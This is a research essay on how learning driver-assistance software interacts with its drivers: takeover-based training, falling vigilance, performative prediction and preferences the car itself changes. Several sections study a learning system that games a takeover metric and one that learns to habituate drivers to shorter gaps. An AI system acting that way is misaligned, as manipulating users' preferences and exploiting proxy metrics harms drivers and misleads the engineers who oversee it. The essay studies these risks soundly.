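Drivers often take over without being in danger, and they care about driving style. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites studies in which drivers trusted the car less when it drove differently from them. There is also evidence that keen users are overrepresented in research. The people surveyed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) were early adopters of Tesla's systems, and the researchers warn that they don't represent users in general. But we don't know how much such selection has influenced any real car's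 software.

A driver who switches the system off only before long bends stays in the data as a satisfied user of straight roads.

### The car copies a habit it encouraged

A personalised car can record the effects of its own assistance as the driver's preference. Suppose steering support makes a driver comfortable at 113 km/h, although she would drive at 106 km/h without it. The car records 113 km/h as her preference and adopts it. That speed then becomes normal for her, and any further increase starts from there.

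The two parts of this process have been observed separately. The speeds in the example are close to the averages from the steering-guidance experiment, in which the car didn't learn. Schwager and colleagues built a function that did learn, and it copied even a speed setting that took the car over the limit. They did not test whether using the function had made drivers want to go faster.

A car that learns only from corrections has some protection against learning the wrong behaviour, because a driver who is content with the speed doesn't correct it. But if she drifts into speeding and the car adopts her speed, it won't slow down again until she notices and corrects it. Another safeguard is to give the car a second goal. The controller in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* imitates how its driver follows other cars, but its reward also depends on keeping traffic stable, so it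 doesn't copy her completely.

### What a falling takeover rate can mean

Takeovers are easy to count, and companies have good reasons to want fewer of them. All 17 drivers in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) would have been more satisfied with their speed-control function if they had needed to correct it less. According to *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026), people typically judge companies' self-driving systems by unplanned takeovers, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles reports every year.

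The takeover rate can fall because the car has improved or because the driver has become less watchful. In the illustration, takeovers halved from 1.00 to 0.50 per 1,000 km because the driver relaxed, and uncaught errors rose to 0.61. If she had stayed watchful and the car had made half as many errors, takeovers would also have fallen to 0.50, but uncaught errors would have fallen to 0.06, one-eleventh as many.

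Drivers may also avoid taking over to preserve a streak. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) counts how far a driver has gone without taking over. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that any takeover ends the streak, even one to avoid a pothole. Critics say this encourages people to let the car's errors pass, such as driving past a do-not-enter sign. Some drivers protect their streak by pressing the "park" button to regain control. An engineer who trains a model on logs of these drives could mistake a driver's interest in the streak for satisfaction with the car.

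The number of takeovers is therefore a poor target. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physical AI* that the same is true for robots, because a robot that needs less human help may save money, but one that goes without help it needs can be unsafe.

To tell whether the car has improved or the driver is watching it less closely, engineers need evidence that doesn't depend on whether the driver took over. At least three sources can provide it.

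Cameras can show whether drivers look at the road less than before. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) combines driver and vehicle data into a measure of attention, and its results on real-world data agreed with earlier research on complacency. But a driver can look at the road without noticing an error. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) notes that it is still uncertain how well visible engagement predicts whether a driver understands the situation and can control the car.

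Engineers could estimate vigilance, the share of the car's errors that drivers catch, by having people or software check randomly chosen stretches of driving for errors without knowing whether the driver took over. Suppose 100,000 km of logs contain 100 takeovers, all of them justified. Vigilance was about 0.9 if the check finds 111 errors, and about 0.45 if it finds 222.

To reveal errors that drivers ignored, checks of the car's driving have to include uneventful driving as well as takeovers. Some of this checking already happens. According to Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, hundreds of Tesla workers in Utah watch video from cars using FSD and mark good and bad driving. The simulator that Ren and colleagues used checked for collisions automatically, but only in scenes built from takeovers.

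Engineers could run controlled probes, in which they stage small, harmless errors and count how many of them drivers correct. If drivers correct 90 of 200 staged drifts, their vigilance for that kind of drift is 0.45, and dividing the logged takeovers by 0.45 gives an estimate of the true number of errors. This is the most direct method, but also the hardest to justify on a public road. On a test track, drivers may be more alert than usual, and after a few staged errors they will start looking for the next one. Asking drivers what they have noticed raises a similar problem. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* notes that a question can take up attention the driver needs for the manoeuvre.

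### Auto-induced distributional shift

People other than drivers also change their behaviour in response to software that learns from them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. This shift happens when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, meaning the mix of people and behaviour in its data.

Their main example is a program that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts what people will click on. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its readership easier to predict. The readership could become easier to predict because moderate readers leave, or because those who stay grow to like what the program shows them. Drivers who get annoyed and stop using the car are like the readers who leave, and the commuter who relaxes is like the readers whose tastes change.

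Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be good. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions is meant to make them brake, so that its predictions turn out to be wrong.

They also tested whether a learning program would exploit the shift to improve its score. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round but lowered its score in the next by a full point. The researchers trained the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always have defected, and with a standard learning algorithm it almost always did.

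They then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the rewards were the same. Copies that happened to cooperate were more likely to be in a favourable situation when selection happened, so they tended to survive. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but selection had favoured programs for influencing the future, an effect the training was supposed to ignore.

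Something similar could happen across a fleet if a manufacturer gave several versions of its software to different groups of drivers for a few months and kept the version with the fewest takeovers. Of two equally good versions, it would keep the one that made drivers less watchful, because those drivers would take over less often. This could happen even if nobody designed the software to have that effect and the software had no plan to deceive drivers.

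Krueger and colleagues propose moving the programs between environments, so that no program benefits from changes it has caused. A manufacturer could similarly rotate software versions between groups of drivers. Moving the programs worked in the small tests but not in the researchers' simulation of news recommendation, so rotating software versions might not work for cars.

### When repeated retraining settles down

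Another theory, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), covers repeated updates to a model. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank regularly retrains its model on recent customers, each new model learns from people the previous one affected.

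In their framework, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. Each retraining picks the settings that would have done best on the data from the last model:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(current))

Retraining settles down if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how much the data change when the model changes a little, β limits how sharply the training signal can change with the data or the model, and γ measures how strongly the loss favours a single best model. Under this condition, each change to the model is at most εβ/γ times as large as the one before.

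Suppose εβ/γ is 0.5, and the first update moves the car 8 centimetres closer to the lorries. Drivers then react a little differently, and the second update moves it at most another 4 centimetres, the third at most 2, and so on, so the total stays below 16 centimetres. If the ratio is 1.5, the second step could be 12 centimetres and the third 18. The steps might still shrink in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

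For cars, the condition means that drivers must not react too strongly to small changes in the software, or retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model flips between two extremes forever. A manufacturer could get into a similar cycle. An assertive release might alarm drivers and make them take over more often, so the engineers make the next release timid. Drivers then relax and take over less, and the engineers make the car assertive again.

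The theorem doesn't apply directly to real driving software. It requires the loss to have a simple bowl shape, which the loss of a large neural network usually doesn't have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that the guarantee disappears if any one of the conditions fails. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That isn't true for the commuter, whose vigilance falls over the months while the software stays the same.

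Retraining may settle on a bad model. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might have a lower loss on the data that model would produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to the model with the lowest loss on its own data if people react weakly enough and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining settles on the worst possible model. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which still meets the condition for retraining to settle.

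A more basic problem is that all of these results concern how well a model does on its own loss. If the loss counts takeovers, a car whose driver has stopped watching gets a perfect score, because the driver never takes over. The developer in the illustration reached a stable result at one takeover per 1,000 km, but the car was making twice as many errors as at the start.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model for a wider range of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. To apply this, a carmaker would keep old logs, including those from the weeks when drivers were still watchful.

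*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) combines repeated retraining with a method that uses a small set of trustworthy labels to make better use of a large unlabelled set. This would suit a manufacturer that has millions of stretches of driving in its logs but can afford to have experts judge only a few thousand. Adding more labels wouldn't help if they all came from takeovers, because they would share the same bias.

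### When the loop makes driving safer

Software can improve faster than drivers relax. In the illustration, vigilance fell from 0.9 to 0.45, so the share of errors that nobody caught rose from 10% to 55%. To keep the number of uncaught errors from rising, the car's true errors would have to fall by a factor of 5.5, from 1.11 to 0.20 per 1,000 km. Drivers would then take over 0.09 times per 1,000 km, one eleventh of the original rate. Any larger drop in errors would make driving safer overall.

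If the car's errors fell by a factor of ten, to 0.11, its driver could stop watching altogether and no more errors would go uncaught than at the start. The car needs to improve less to offset a drop in vigilance if its driver was inattentive to begin with. If the driver's vigilance falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the uncaught share rises only from 60% to 80%, and the car is safer as long as its errors fall by more than a quarter.

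The update by Ren and colleagues reduced failures in their difficult scenes from 171 to 108, or by 37%. If the car's errors on ordinary roads fell by the same share, this would offset a drop in vigilance from 0.9 to about 0.84 at most. One update of this size therefore can't offset a large loss of vigilance, but several in a row might.

The car may spend years making mistakes rarely, but still too often. Carscoops reports that Guy Mangiamele, who directs a company that tests car technology, told the *New York Times* that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles (about 800 or 1,600 kilometres) before making a mistake. Someone who drives 50 kilometres a day would go 16 to 32 days between mistakes, long enough to stop expecting one.

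Crash statistics are the best evidence for the optimistic view, because they count errors that neither the car nor the driver prevented. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports Tesla's figures for North America over the past year. Cars using FSD had one serious collision per 6.0 million miles, compared with one per 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it, so the FSD figure includes collisions where the driver took over just before impact.

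We would not expect figures this good if drivers' inattention had cancelled out all the benefits of the software. But drivers choose where to use FSD, and they may drive manually where it is most dangerous. Reuters also found that Tesla's comparison with the average American car was misleading, because it mixed crashes of different severity and compared new cars with much older ones. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids the problem of the difference in age. Neither comparison shows whether training on takeovers made the software better or worse from one release to the next.

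Loss of trust can also slow this loop. In the robot studies, failures lowered people's trust, and people with less trust stepped in more. So if a car gets noticeably worse, its drivers should start watching it again and give the engineers more corrections to learn from. This works best for obvious errors, such as sudden braking, and may never happen if the car moves only a few centimetres closer to lorries with each update.

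### How well the evidence supports each link

In the table, "shown" means that researchers have measured the effect in drivers, "partly shown" means that they have measured something close to it or found it in another setting, and "only argued" means that the effect is supported only by reasoning.

| Link | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers become less vigilant as they get used to the car | They look away more in several field studies, but not in all, and none measured vigilance itself | Partly shown |
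| Less vigilant drivers correct fewer of the same errors | Simulator studies of silent failures, and supervisors of robots who trusted them more | Partly shown |
| Missing or late corrections produce a worse policy | Simulations with artificial experts | Partly shown |
| Drivers who feel supported take more risk | They drove faster with steering guidance in a simulator | Shown, over minutes |
| The car responds by supporting them more and replaces them | Reasoning by Melman and colleagues | Only argued |
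| Drivers who dislike the car's style use it less | Trust declines when styles differ, and takeovers without danger are common | Partly shown |
| Training on the remaining drivers makes the car worse for others | Analogy with news recommendation | Only argued |
| A personalised car copies its driver's speed | Schwager and colleagues' learning function, in a simulator | Shown |
| The car itself had encouraged the speed it copied | Separate experiments on the two halves | Only argued |

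No study appears to cover the whole loop, in which drivers adapt to a car, the car learns from their changed behaviour, and the same drivers use the new version for long enough to adapt again. Researchers who study adaptation usually give people a car that doesn't learn from them, while those who study how cars learn often replace the driver with a program. For example, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) presents a method that steadily reduces how often a simulated car needs human help, but the researchers tested it only with a simulated expert, which doesn't get bored as the car improves.

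Schwager and colleagues came closest, because they had the same people drive with each new version of their function. But each drive lasted only about three and a half minutes, and they didn't measure vigilance. They suggest following drivers for longer to see whether corrections ever fall to zero. Without a measure of vigilance, zero corrections could mean that the car had learned exactly what its drivers wanted or that the drivers had stopped paying attention.

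## If the car changes what its driver wants, which preferences should it follow?

A third reason a driver might stop correcting her car is that she may have come to like what it does. Suppose the commuter used to keep a gap of two seconds to the vehicle in front. Her car keeps one second, and after some months she finds that normal and would choose it herself. She is paying attention, so engineers can correctly infer from her lack of corrections that she is content with the gap. They still have to decide whether the car should follow a preference that it produced.

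### How far drivers' preferences change

A car's following distance can affect how closely its driver follows other cars within an afternoon. In *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020) had people follow a car through a simulated town, first driving manually and then with automation that kept a gap of either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. When they drove manually again, their average gap was 2.7 seconds, down from 3.78. It shrank by 1.25 seconds after the 0.5-second setting and by 0.9 seconds after the 1.5-second setting.

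All 28 people in the analysis did the manual drive first, and there was no comparison group that drove without automation, so some of the reduction may come from getting used to the simulator. Familiarity wouldn't explain the difference between the two settings, because their order varied.

After the 0.5-second setting, 84% of drivers disagreed that the car had kept a safe distance, and most wanted a longer gap. Their accounts of whether their own driving had changed did not match what they had done. A car would shorten its gap if it learned from how these people drove, but lengthen it if it asked them what they wanted.

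The experiment took about two and a half hours, so it cannot show whether months of use would also change what drivers say they want.

Engineers would also have to distinguish a changed preference from an inconsistent answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked 404 people in three to five sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair was repeated, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have settled on a simpler rule, while others varied without a pattern. The researchers think an AI system should respond to real changes of mind and ignore answers that vary because somebody is tired, but they leave open whether it should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. Choosing how closely to follow another car is a very different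 decision, but repeating a question over several weeks would work for drivers too.

### A model in which the driver can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the person can change as well. For a car, it would contain:

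- **States.** These include the positions and speeds of the vehicles on the road.
- **Actions.** The car can keep a short gap or a long one, for example.
- **The driver's condition, θ.** This covers everything about her that affects how she judges the car, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- **A transition rule.** It gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current ones and the car's action.
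- **A reward function for each θ.** A nervous driver and a relaxed one can give the same action different scores.

Because the car's actions can change θ, engineers have to choose whose scores to add up. Let R(a, θ) be the score that a driver in condition θ gives to action a. Two of the simplest choices are

real-time reward = R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + …

initial reward = R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₀) + R(a₂, θ₀) + …

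Real-time reward evaluates each action by the driver's preferences at that moment, while initial reward evaluates every action by the preferences she had at the start.

### A short gap that the driver learns to like

In this invented example, a wary driver gives a month with a short gap a score of −1 and a month with a long gap +1. One month with a short gap makes her permanently habituated. She then gives a month with a short gap +2 and still gives a month with a long gap +1.

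Over H months, a car that always keeps a short gap earns −1 in the first month and 2 in each later month, so its total real-time reward is −1 + 2(H − 1) = 2H − 3. A car that always keeps a long gap earns H in total.

| Months (H) | Short gap, real-time reward | Long gap, real-time reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 21 | 12 |

Habituating the driver yields more total reward once H exceeds 3. If engineers train the software to maximise real-time reward over a year, it will learn to make her uncomfortable for a month, even if nobody intends this, because she is easier to please afterwards.

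With initial reward, a driver who starts out wary gives the short gap −H and the long gap H, so the car always chooses the long gap. But if she was already habituated at the start, perhaps by her previous car, she gives the short gap 2H and the long gap only H, so the car chooses the short gap. If a near miss makes her wary again in the sixth month, the car still maximises the score she would have given at the start, so it stays close to the vehicle in front until she is used to it again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that asking her again from time to time may not help, because a habituated driver may ask to keep the short gap.

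Maximising initial reward can also leave people unhappy with something they once wanted. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and remain one.

The case against real-time reward depends on comparing the scores of two different versions of the driver. If the habituated driver gave the short gap +1 instead of +2, the short gap would earn H − 2 and never catch up. Engineers make the same kind of comparison when they add up satisfaction ratings from different months. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

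### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which resemble methods already in use. The table's third column shows how each one applies to the illustration, for a driver who starts out wary and would stay wary if the car kept its usual long gap.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Gap chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The driver at each moment | Short, if H exceeds 3 | Often rewards changing the driver |
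| Final reward | The driver at the end, looking back | Short | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | The driver at the start | Long | Can lock in her first preference |
| Natural shifts | The driver as she would have become without the system | Long | Cannot help her improve on that, and can still cause harm |
| Constrained real-time reward | The driver at each moment, but the car may not alter how she develops | Long | May allow little except doing nothing |
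| Myopic reward | The driver now, with no thought for later | Long | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designers consider right | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her | Long | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if no version of the driver rates it worse than leaving things alone. Among these policies, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version without becoming worse for another. In the illustration, the wary driver rates every month with a short gap two points lower than a month with the long gap, so only the long gap is allowed.

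Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits influence people would not want or is too cautious to be useful. Their few small, invented examples prove that an objective can fail, but not that it would fail in a real car. They also assume that the system already knows how each version of the person would score everything. In practice the system would have to learn this, which makes the problem harder.

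The scores alone may not be enough to tell a bad influence from a good one. Carroll and colleagues describe two cases with identical numbers. In one, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and he is glad of the change. In the other, a fitness app nudges a tired woman into exercising, and she is glad afterwards. The short-gap numbers would also fit a nervous driver whose car gets her used to motorways. Most people would welcome that, but no formula that uses only the scores could distinguish it from getting her used to tailgating.

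### What a shorter horizon does and does not fix

The habituating policy collects more total reward only over periods longer than three months, so one remedy is to shorten the training horizon, the period over which the car adds up rewards. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps in two ways. Some kinds of influence take longer than the horizon, so the software cannot learn them in training. Others are still possible, but the reward they bring within the horizon no longer makes up for the reward lost at first.

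They also prove a result in the other direction, for cases with two conditions, no chance events and no way back to the first condition. Real-time reward will favour the change over a long enough horizon if the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it. In the illustration, these averages are 2 and 1.

But some influence brings an immediate benefit and does harm later. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less, which is one reason YouTube explored optimizing its recommendations over longer periods. A car might similarly please its driver by squeezing into a small gap to save a minute, but make her trust it less on later trips. Software that evaluates each trip separately doesn't account for that loss of trust.

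A short horizon also doesn't help a driver who is already habituated. The cruise control in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) adjusts to the gap its driver currently prefers. Drivers pressed the pedals much less often than with an ordinary controller, which the researchers took as a sign of comfort and trust. A system like this has no incentive to change its driver's preferences, but if something else has made her like short gaps, it will keep short gaps.

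The cars that Ren and colleagues studied plan six seconds ahead, which is far too short to gain anything from changing a driver's taste. But if a manufacturer chooses between releases by how satisfied drivers are after six months, it could end up choosing the release that gets drivers used to the way it drives.

### Limits on what a driver can choose

One answer is that a car doesn't have to satisfy every sincere preference. A driver who has come to like following half a second behind the car ahead is no better able to stop in time than she was before. Traffic law and safety margins can rule out that gap however her preferences have changed, and the car can then follow her preferences among the options that remain.

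*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) offers a partial solution. Its reward has one part for the basic driving task and separate parts for comfort, speed, aggressiveness and efficiency, and the user's preferences affect only these style parts. The researchers tested the method in simulated city traffic. A reward can only discourage unsafe driving, though, so a firm limit would need a separate rule that the learned policy cannot override.

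Limiting what the car may do reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the car may keep any gap between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, it can still shift a driver's preference from one end of that range to the other, but the shift matters less. Whoever sets the limits also puts their own judgement above the driver's, as with a privileged reward. That is easier to defend for a minimum gap, which protects other people, than for a limit on how briskly the car pulls away from traffic lights.

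### Passengers and other road users

The illustration counts only the driver's scores, but the gap also affects her passenger and the person in the car ahead. Suppose the driver ahead scores being followed closely at −1 and being followed at a distance at 0, and is a different person on each trip, so never gets used to the short gap. If the scores of the drivers ahead and behind count equally, the short gap earns a total of (2H − 3) − H = H − 3. The long gap earns H, so habituating the driver to the short gap never gives a higher total.

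This seems to be the strongest practical reply for following distance, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which of the driver's preferences are the real ones. But it needs information that cars don't collect. Passengers can't show their preferences through the pedals, and the log doesn't record how the driver ahead reacts, except perhaps when that driver changes lanes.

Researchers can ask such people directly. In *Analysis of Truck Driver Behavior to Design Different Lane Change Styles* (2020), participants sat in a simulated car near an automated truck and judged the truck's lane changes. Gros, Kester and colleagues set out to model what society, and not only users, wants from automated vehicles in *Modelling Societal Preferences for Automated Vehicle Behaviour with Ethical Goal Functions*. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) recommends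 including other road users, regulators and designers when evaluating whether people really control a partially automated car.

Other road users can change too. *The effect of visual advanced driver assistance systems* (Ariansyah, Pardamean and Caruso, 2022) cites studies in which sharing the road with automated vehicles negatively affected the gaps human drivers kept. If close following became normal, the people in front might stop objecting to it, and their scores would then no longer protect anyone. Carroll and colleagues think their model could be extended to a group's changing preferences, which would raise the same question of whose judgement counts, and when.

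### Influence that drivers may welcome

A car that never changed its driver would have to leave a nervous beginner nervous, even if it drove well. If she instead grows comfortable as she sees the car handle one bend after another, her comfort is justified, because she is learning something true about it. But justified and unjustified trust can grow at the same time. AAA's *Trust but Verify* describes a study of 30 drivers who became more comfortable with driver assistance over several weeks, while their attention tended to drop. They also, sensibly, used the systems more when motorway driving was less demanding.

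It may help to ask whether a driver's beliefs or her tastes have changed. If she accepts a shorter gap because she has learned that the car brakes sooner than she can, engineers can check whether she is right, but if she has merely got used to the gap, there is no belief to check. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be odd to call a change of belief a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that software can reliably separate the two.

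In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a survey about AI in general, 18% of respondents opposed systems that try to influence their users, mainly because they wanted to make their own decisions or wanted the AI to be neutral. But a car cannot be neutral about following distance, because it has to keep some gap and its driver will get used to that gap.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing how preferences change instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. They review evidence that people often form preferences by using things and making choices, especially when they had no firm view beforehand. Few drivers have a firm view on whether a following gap of 1.8 seconds is better than one of 2.1. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to change in ways that people endorse on reflection and that rest on accurate information. They also want to limit how much and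 how fast a system can influence its users. Both limits are necessary, because a car limited to shortening its gap by 0.1 seconds a month could still go from two seconds to one in ten months.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that satisfying a preference an AI system has induced is not the same as helping someone flourish. People also need real options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse and to change their minds. The commuter's car could therefore keep her original two-second setting available and tell her that a one-second gap at 110 km/h leaves about 31 metres. If she still chooses one second, and the law and the people around her can accept it, the case for following her new preference is much stronger than if she had only stopped pressing the brake.

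## Does building human risk judgement into the car's reward function help?

If a car slows down and moves over where its driver would have, she has less to correct and less to get used to. This is the idea behind the first remedy Melman, Beckers and Abbink proposed, a reward function that scores driving by how risky it would feel to a person. In *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, a review of 200 driver models, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) add that a car that drives like a person may feel more familiar to passengers and other drivers.

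The aim is to make the car react to the same dangers as a person would, and about as strongly. The car is not meant to copy a particular driver, because many people prefer to be driven more cautiously than they drive.

Such a score could also help a car that learns. The score depends on the car's position and surroundings, so it rises when the commuter's car drifts towards the lorries, whether or not she corrects the drift.

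### Measuring the field

The psychologists Näätänen and Summala proposed in 1976 that perceived risk is the probability a driver assigns to an event multiplied by how bad the event would be. In their theory, drivers do nothing about risk until it passes a threshold, which is a form of satisficing.

To turn this into a formula, researchers at Delft first had to find out which parts of the road drivers treat as places their car might end up. In *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020), eight people drove a simulator at a constant 90 km/h on a straight, empty road. In each person's 308 trials, a low, narrow obstacle suddenly appeared at one of 77 positions 25 to 175 metres ahead. The drivers said aloud how much steering they needed at that moment, and the researchers recorded how far they turned the wheel in the first second.

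At 70 of the 77 positions, a car that went straight would have missed the obstacle by at least 22 centimetres. All eight drivers still steered away from some of these obstacles, so the area they cared about was wider than the car. They steered less the farther away the obstacle was, ahead or to the side. What they said closely matched what they did, with an average correlation of 0.86, but the size of the area varied a lot from driver to driver.

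For most drivers, the area was wide near the car, narrower in the middle and wide again farther off. Kolekar and colleagues think the wide part near the car came from drivers being startled. They left that part out of their later model, which covers objects the driver can see coming.

### From the field to speed and steering

That model is the driver's risk field, which Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) present in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*. It starts from the path the car will follow if the driver holds the wheel still. For any point on the road, *s* is the distance along this path and *d* is the distance to the side of it. The field at that point is *z*:

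height: a = p × (s − v × t)²

width: σ = (m + k × |δ|) × s + c

field: z = a × e^(−d² / (2σ²))

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is how many seconds the driver looks ahead, and δ is the steering angle. The field is highest at the car and falls to zero at the distance v × t, so it gets longer as the car speeds up. It also widens with distance and when the driver turns the wheel, because people steer less precisely at larger angles. The constants *p*, *m*, *k* and *c* set its shape. *k* can differ between the inside and outside of a bend, and a field that widens more on the outside makes the model cut corners.

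A second map gives each point a cost for being there. In the simulations, the driver's own lane cost 0, the area outside it 500 and another car 2,500. The perceived risk is the sum over a grid of points:

risk = sum of (z × cost)

The program then compares the risk with the driver's threshold.

- **Risk below the threshold.** The car follows the direction of the road and adjusts its speed towards the one the driver wants.
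- **Risk above the threshold, but steering is enough.** The car steers just far enough to bring the risk down to the threshold, and can continue to speed up.
- **Steering is not enough, or the car is already going faster than the driver wants.** The car steers to wherever the risk is lowest and slows down.

For example, a car is going straight at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and will pass a parked car. To keep the sum short, suppose the parked car covers eight grid points, all 30 metres ahead and 1.5 metres from the middle of the path. The moving car is two metres wide, so it would pass with 50 centimetres to spare. With the values from the simulations (p = 0.0064, t = 3.5, m = 0.001 and c = 0.5):

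a = 0.0064 × (30 − 70)² = 10.24

σ = 0.001 × 30 + 0.5 = 0.53

z = 10.24 × e^(−1.5² / (2 × 0.53²)) ≈ 0.1866

risk = 8 × 0.1866 × 2,500 ≈ 3,732

The threshold for normal driving was 3,000, so the car would have to react. Moving its path about four centimetres farther away would be enough. If it had no room to move, it could slow to about 68 km/h instead. With the threshold for sporty driving, 5,200, it would keep its path and speed.

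### Seven situations with one set of rules

Kolekar and colleagues fitted the model to one person, a 25-year-old man who drove a simulated track 20 times, ten normally and ten at a faster pace. They could reproduce his faster driving by changing only the threshold, the speed he wanted and how hard he accelerated.

Kolekar and colleagues then ran the model in seven situations and compared the results with earlier studies of other people. In their supplement, they cite support from studies on roads or test tracks for six of the seven. One of these studies covers 8,400 cars on 35 bends, and another covers more than 184,000 pairs of vehicles on Chinese highways.

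| Situation | What both people and the model do | Where the match is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Bends | Drive faster and cut corners less on gentler bends | |
| Lane width | Drive faster and wander more in wider lanes | |
| Parked car partly in the lane | Move away and slow down | |
| Objects beside the road | Move away from the more dangerous side, and slow down if both sides are dangerous | The human evidence is from simulators only |
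| Following a car | Keep about the same time gap at different speeds | The model keeps a longer gap than the average driver |
| Overtaking | Take longer to pass a faster car, measured in distance | The model does not return fully to its own lane |
| Oncoming traffic | Move away from it | The model slows down, but drivers in the main comparison study did not significantly |

This is a wide range for so few rules, especially as earlier models usually covered only one situation each. But the researchers compared trends, such as whether speed rises with lane width, rather than exact speeds or paths. Other models might produce the same trends.

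The model also wrongly speeds up at junctions because there is more empty road ahead, while a person slows down in case somebody is coming. *Driver's risk field* (Kolekar, 2021) lists other limitations: the field covers only what is in front of the car, it does not account for reactions from other traffic, and the program was too slow to run while driving. A manufacturer would have to solve all of these problems before using the model to control a car.

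### A parked van on a test track

Melman and colleagues mention an on-road study in which a test car using this model moved over for a parked vehicle much as a person would, but they give no figures or reference. They probably mean the trial in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021), which took place on a Nissan test track in Japan, not on a public road.

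Eight of Nissan's test drivers drove five laps in a Nissan Leaf. On another day, the car drove them round the same track for 12 laps while they said what they thought of its driving. They could take over whenever they wanted. The track had nine sections with bends, two junctions and one section with a van parked just outside the lane. The researchers called a pass through a section risky if the driver took over or said, for example, that the car was too close to the kerb. They then checked whether the risk field had given a high score in the same places.

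| | Passes | Fit between score and share of risky passes (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bends | 855 | 0.98 |
| Parked van | 95 | 0.59 |
| Junctions | 190 | Inconclusive |

An r² of 1 means the fitted curve matches the data perfectly. The figures look better than they would for single passes, because the researchers grouped passes with similar scores and averaged over the drivers. Still, nobody complained or took over in a bend or beside the van when the score was in its lowest range. The score also depended on how the car drove, not just on how sharp a bend was. It was low in the sharpest bend, where the car slowed down a lot, and high in a gentler one, where the car went close to the kerb.

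The van stood outside the lane. A measure such as time-to-line-crossing depends only on the lane edge, so it would be the same with or without the van. The risk field extends past the edge and can include the van. However, there were only 95 passes, and none had a very high score.

The trial doesn't show that a car with this reward function needs fewer takeovers. The researchers had planned to compare six ways of controlling the car, including the risk-field model, a cautious version of it and a replay of human driving, but they dropped the comparison because the car could not follow the planned paths accurately enough. They did show that the score can predict when a driver will object, which is a good reason to run the comparison with a car that can follow the paths.

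### Copying human errors of judgement

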